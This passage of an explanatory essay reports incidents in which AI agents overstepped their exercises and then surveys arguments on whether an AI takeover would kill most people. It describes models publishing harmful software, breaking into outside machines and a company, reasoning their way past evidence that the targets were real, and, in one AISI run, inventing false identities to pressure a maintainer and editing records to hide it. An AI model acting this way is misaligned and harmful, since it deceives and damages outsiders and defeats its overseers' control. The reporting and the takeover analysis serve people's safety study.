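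By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now found that the models had been reckless, continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm, and biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic also conceded that it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It still found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, co-operated with other agents, or tried to escape oversight.

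The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its harmful software on the real internet would not be okay. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the original had seen, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

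Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said it was real from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the evidence suggested a real internet or a fake one. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

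A reminder of which systems were in bounds had a similar, short-lived effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This behavior is close to recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*, although it is unclear how aware the model was of the risk. Tools that translate its internal activity into words sometimes described the systems as real while it was writing that they were simulated, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls their evidence weak.

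Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It took permission into account but did not check that it had any. When researchers paused the run and asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. In replays, adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut that share to zero.

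### The model that stopped

The internal research model was the newest of the three models under review in July and the only one that stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring and noted cautiously that it was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

The replays make this look more like luck. When Anthropic ran the model again from the moment it recognised the company's name, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 90% within about 400. But if the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a single decision, good or bad, is weak evidence of a model's character. Error-incoherence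 was designed to measure this kind of variation between attempts.

The model's belief about whether the company was real affected its behavior. It never backed off when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. When its instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

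The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end the session. The command failed because of another mistake in the set-up. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

### How newer models behaved in re-tests

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and ran its current models through them.

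| What the model did | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to get out of its closed-off computer during ordinary technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attacked a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The severely harmful actions in the first row include breaking into an outsider's system and deceiving a person. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models also did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. It is hard to say how worrying harm is when a model has correctly identified a simulation. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that its surroundings were fake when it was on the real internet.

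Behavior did not improve steadily as models became more capable. In the hacking exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either of the newest models. Anthropic can partly explain why Mythos 5 was an exception. It had trained one version on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released another version, trained without those tasks, because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. A version with more of this training showed much less biased reasoning.

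The last row of the table also has an exception. An Opus model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, which supports OpenAI's view that cheating in training helped cause the real attack.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express describes that report as a separate study of how AI is speeding up the company's research.

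### The attempt to deceive a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

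In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

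This involved deceiving people, which hardly featured in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's reassuring finding that Claude never tried to conceal evidence covers only the company's own four incidents, not AISI's.

The Matplotlib agent and Mythos 5 each targeted a volunteer who could block code they wanted accepted. The Matplotlib agent attacked the man's character after he refused its code. Mythos 5 used invented identities to press for approval, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its exercise. It is unclear how far Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was real. It may have thought it was deceiving a fictional character, but if it knew he was real, it was willing to deceive a real person to complete the exercise.

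### Rogue machines, bad tests or recklessness

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass the test they had been given, and so was every model in Anthropic's incidents. The nearest thing to an independent goal was the Hugging Face attackers' aim of helping one another. Some early coverage described these agents as rebels. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a television station's headline that OpenAI's technology "acted on its own", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes models that broke out of their test to steal the answers. The description is partly accurate, because no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they worked hard to get past the barriers OpenAI had set. It is misleading if it suggests that most of them had dropped their assignment for a goal of their own.

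The opposite reading blames the people who built the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", which is accurate for Anthropic's incidents, where the models already had a way out. OpenAI's case also involved plenty of human fault. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but according to OpenAI, those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The company had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

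Bad tests cannot fully explain this behavior, though, because different models behaved very differently in the same test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%. AISI also found that some of its agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. Faulty tests gave these models an opportunity to overstep, and often a reason, but how they responded depended on their training.

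Anthropic's September reading, that the models were reckless and had no hidden goals, fits its own incidents best. It is too mild for Hugging Face, where many of the attackers knew they were breaking into a real company without permission and did so deliberately. Under the Code, that would count as purpose, even though the harm was only a means. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face, and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

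None of this was malicious, except possibly the blog post about Shambaugh. The large incidents look most like the indifference Omohundro described in his chess robot, though the agents showed some scruples and their mistakes made the harm worse. The Hugging Face attackers spent days on a plan that looked sensible but rested on a false belief about the system they were dealing with. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of mistake, but unlike them, the attackers knew their plan would harm someone else.

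The agents' skill did little to limit the harm. Mythos 5 meant its software for one fictional company, but anyone on the internet could install it. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed it belonged to security companies, which inspect new software in isolation. The public software library that hosted it removed it within an hour. Mythos 5 had arranged neither the isolation nor the removal, and it was preparing another harmful package when its session ran out.

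## Whether an AI that took control would kill most people

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which could damage servers, an AI that had taken over the world would have power over most people's lives. Even if it hated nobody, it might kill people to win control, or afterwards to stop them from interfering. Those deaths would be instrumental harm. People might also die because its factories and power stations made the Earth uninhabitable, which would be collateral harm.

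### Killing to win and to stay in power

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to ensure victory without killing them. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, for example by starting a pandemic. But human coups usually kill few people, which moderately persuaded Greenblatt that an AI takeover might also kill few. Commenters objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreign customers to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt replied that an AI that gathered power slowly would have little reason for mass killing at any stage, because killing early on would provoke a response and by the end the AI would have won anyway.

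Even a very violent takeover might leave many survivors. An article in Scientific American argues that an AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely scattered.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would have a reason to kill people after taking control, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them all indefinitely.

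One commenter replied that giving every person several AI guards would take few resources beyond those needed to keep that person alive. Another suggested that the AI could destroy our technology instead, since eight billion people without computers could not build a rival. The same commenter conceded that this might be as bad for them, since most people depend on global supply chains to survive.

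### Death by industrial growth

Soares mainly argues that an indifferent AI would use whatever energy it could get, including what is stored in living things. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. At that rate, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. An AI that had already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain very little from that energy, but one that had just taken over might use it to grow faster.

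The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, thought it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Computers turn the energy they use into heat. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If power use grew 600-fold, and the extra power did not come from sunlight already reaching the Earth, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the surface by roughly 7°C. If industry doubled every month, that growth would take just over nine months.

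### What it would cost to spare the Earth

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes a common claim among people who are relaxed about superintelligence, that it would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of solar collectors and could leave a hole so that light still reaches the Earth.

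From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault pays depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If an AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need to spare all of the Earth's sunlight. Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts, which is about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

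Yudkowsky's essay also argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to be content with a few gigawatts, because AI companies want systems that can solve very hard problems, and training for that rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1, which in 2024 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's set-up and used it to start the program and make it output the answer. The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger example of this persistence. An AI might also have a hundred goals, and it would want all the Sun's energy if just one of them always benefited from more.

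The AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On eating the sun*, a LessWrong post, predicts that even humans will eventually dismantle the Sun. Leaving a hole in the shell would then not be enough, and the AI would have to give up a whole star. But Greenblatt estimates that a star would be far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the resources of an AI that was going to colonise other galaxies.

### How little concern might be enough

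Christiano did not dispute the arithmetic, but he thought it supported the opposite conclusion. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a very weak preference about what happens to people would outweigh that gain. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist.

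Most of what an AI would lose by keeping people alive would come from delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. This takes billions of years, so an expanding AI that waited a year would lose only about a billionth of what it could eventually have. Greenblatt thinks the AI could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. He thinks this would probably take less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would take longer, but probably still less than a year.

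Soares replied that he had been describing only a completely indifferent AI. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it human values in full.

Current models provide some evidence on this question. When a commenter pointed to language models that seem to care about people, Soares replied that sounding caring is not the same as caring, much as in the actress example. Some of the agents at Hugging Face, however, acted on their scruples when they had to give up little to do so. A superintelligence that spared humanity would give up a much smaller share of what it wanted than those agents would have given up by refusing to join the attack. But we don't know whether such scruples would survive the training that produced a superintelligence.

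### When sparing people costs more

The figure of a billionth applies to a patient AI with no rivals. If an AI instead valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of everything it wants by waiting a month, nearly a million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of the reward would come late, and more likely to accept a deal with people.

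Competition between AIs could make an AI lose much more by sparing people. If two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, that AI ends up half the size of the other. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third, so it has given up a sixth of the total to save them. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected a single AI to win so quickly that such contests would be short.

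An AI that cared slightly about people might also fail to act on that concern. People and organisations rarely pursue their smallest priorities well, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but he doesn't rule out that it would fail to save people for this reason.

### How Greenblatt reaches his estimate

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that impatience, competition or error would keep a small motive from being enough. Together these give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that people mostly survive the industrial growth. He raises this a little because the AI might care more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. He then adds two other causes of death.

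| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already killed everyone | 25% of people on average | 5% |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction from all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That leaves about a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so on average about half of all people would die (25% + 26%).

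Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. But the breakdown does show which assumptions matter most, above all the 85%.

Only part of the 85% comes from kindness. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough at about 35%. He put the chance that outsiders would give it a sufficient incentive at about 75%, provided that it was open to such deals and nobody offered more for some other outcome. The outsiders might be aliens the AI expects to meet, who would reward it for having kept people alive. They might also be civilisations too far away to contact, whose wishes the AI takes into account in the hope that they will do the same for its wishes, which is called acausal trade.

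If the two motives were independent and the conditions always held, there would be an 84% chance that the AI had at least one of them (1 − 0.65 × 0.25). But as Greenblatt accepts, they are not independent, because both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. Soares wrote that one version of acausal trade looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he examined it closely. He thought it plausible that an AI would store copies of our brains and sell them to aliens, but most people wouldn't call that survival.

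### What "caring a little" could mean

The argument that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources assumes that the AI would give them some share, however tiny. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that a slight preference needn't lead to any share at all. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

As with the factory and the river, the form of an AI's concern for people can determine whether they survive. In an example from a reader's comment on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood is Greenblatt's organisation), an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so this AI would leave the solar system alone. But if saving people meant a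 delay that lost it a billionth of a billion galaxies, or about 100 billion stars, it would refuse, because that loss is 12,500 times the value it places on all those people. An AI that reserved a hundred-millionth of its resources for people, whatever the total, could accept a loss ten times as large.

Greenblatt answered that he meant enough concern for an AI to give up a small share of its resources. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people who try to maximise total welfare would mostly not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought that this describes humans better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning. No experiment has tested how an AI's concern for people changes as its options grow by a factor of billions, so neither side can cite data.

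An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's companion site. They suppose that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might keep humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as human conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could.

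These examples are meant as illustrations, not predictions, and some are less convincing than others. An AI that understood people well enough to take over would know that they don't want to be edited. If it cared about their wishes even slightly, it would have little reason to ignore this, because leaving them as they are would take almost no extra resources. The examples are more convincing for an AI that cares about something merely associated with people, such as their approval, because it could get more of what it wants from an imitation that takes few resources to make.

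### What malice would change

Malice also matters more because an AI could spare people while giving up very little. In the formula G + wH, an AI that controls the resources of many galaxies loses almost none of G whatever it does to people, so the sign of w largely decides what happens to them. The AI might give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive and well if w is slightly negative, or alive and suffering if w is slightly positive. Early in a takeover, acting on either preference would sacrifice more of G, so a weak preference would matter less.

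Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a footnote that if an AI picked up small preferences from every idea in its training text, without favouring those that people speak of fondly, it would care about Hell about as much as about Heaven. The experiments on training data suggest that kindness transfers at least as easily as hostility, which makes a caring AI more likely than a cruel one, but they don't rule out that cruelty could transfer too.

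Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have a lasting wish to harm people, because if it reflected on its goals, it would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans alive today. The same reasoning counts against a lasting wish to protect those humans, and part of his optimism depends on the AI having that wish.

An AI without malice could also make people suffer. Greenblatt mentions that it might threaten to harm people to extract something from another power that cares about them, or carry out such a threat for payment. People might survive in a state they would consider worse than death, as they might under the reversed goals in the near-miss argument.

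Counting survivors isn't enough to measure how bad a takeover would be. Suppose a decent life is worth 1, death 0, and a life of torment −10. An AI that keeps everyone alive, with a 90% chance of decent lives and a 10% chance of torment, scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly worse than an AI that is certain to kill everyone. If torment were worth −5 instead, the first AI would score 0.4 and be the better outcome. *Varieties of doom*, a post on LessWrong, complains that people use "doom" for a range of outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and react to all of them with the fear of death.

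### Why the estimates differ

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction is overwhelmingly likely |
| Christiano (2023) | About a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions |
| Greenblatt (2025) | About half of all people die on average in a takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin (2026) | About 89% of people die on average in a takeover |

The first row comes from *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the companion site. Yudkowsky and Soares add there that they mean their book's title the way someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, not as a claim of complete certainty.

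Most of the gap between them and Greenblatt comes from his first step, which estimates the chance p that the AI has a motive to keep people alive. If that motive is sufficient 80% of the time, the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people is about 1 − 0.8p. Greenblatt's p of 85% gives 32%, before his small adjustments. His 35% for kindness alone, without aliens or acausal trade, gives 72%. The reader who commented on Redwood Research's copy put p at no more than 15%, which gives at least 88%. Soares thinks p is close to zero, which gives close to 100%. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of people from about 25% to about 35%.

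Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, reaches a high figure with a different argument. He argues that an AI is unlikely to kill about half of humanity and stop there. People would fight desperately once they saw the oceans starting to boil, and the AI would then either lose or wipe them out. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, of which about half kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill a moderate share. The comparison is loose, but the point about resistance is a good objection to Greenblatt's picture of an AI that quietly moves people into shelters. The objection is weaker if the AI has already disarmed everyone.

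Levin also doubts that an AI in control would base its decision on how many galaxies it stood to lose. He writes that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona, so a superintelligence might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. That description does not fit the largest real incidents, in which the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, although they did make serious mistakes.

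Some of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares would say an AI had killed us if it replaced people with an improved imitation. Levin puts keeping a handful of people alive in a zoo in the same category as extinction. Greenblatt doesn't count someone as dead if the AI copies their brain into a computer and they would accept this on reflection, though many people would regard it as death or worse.

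Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact figure should make little difference to how hard people work to prevent a takeover. Even if everyone survived, humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.
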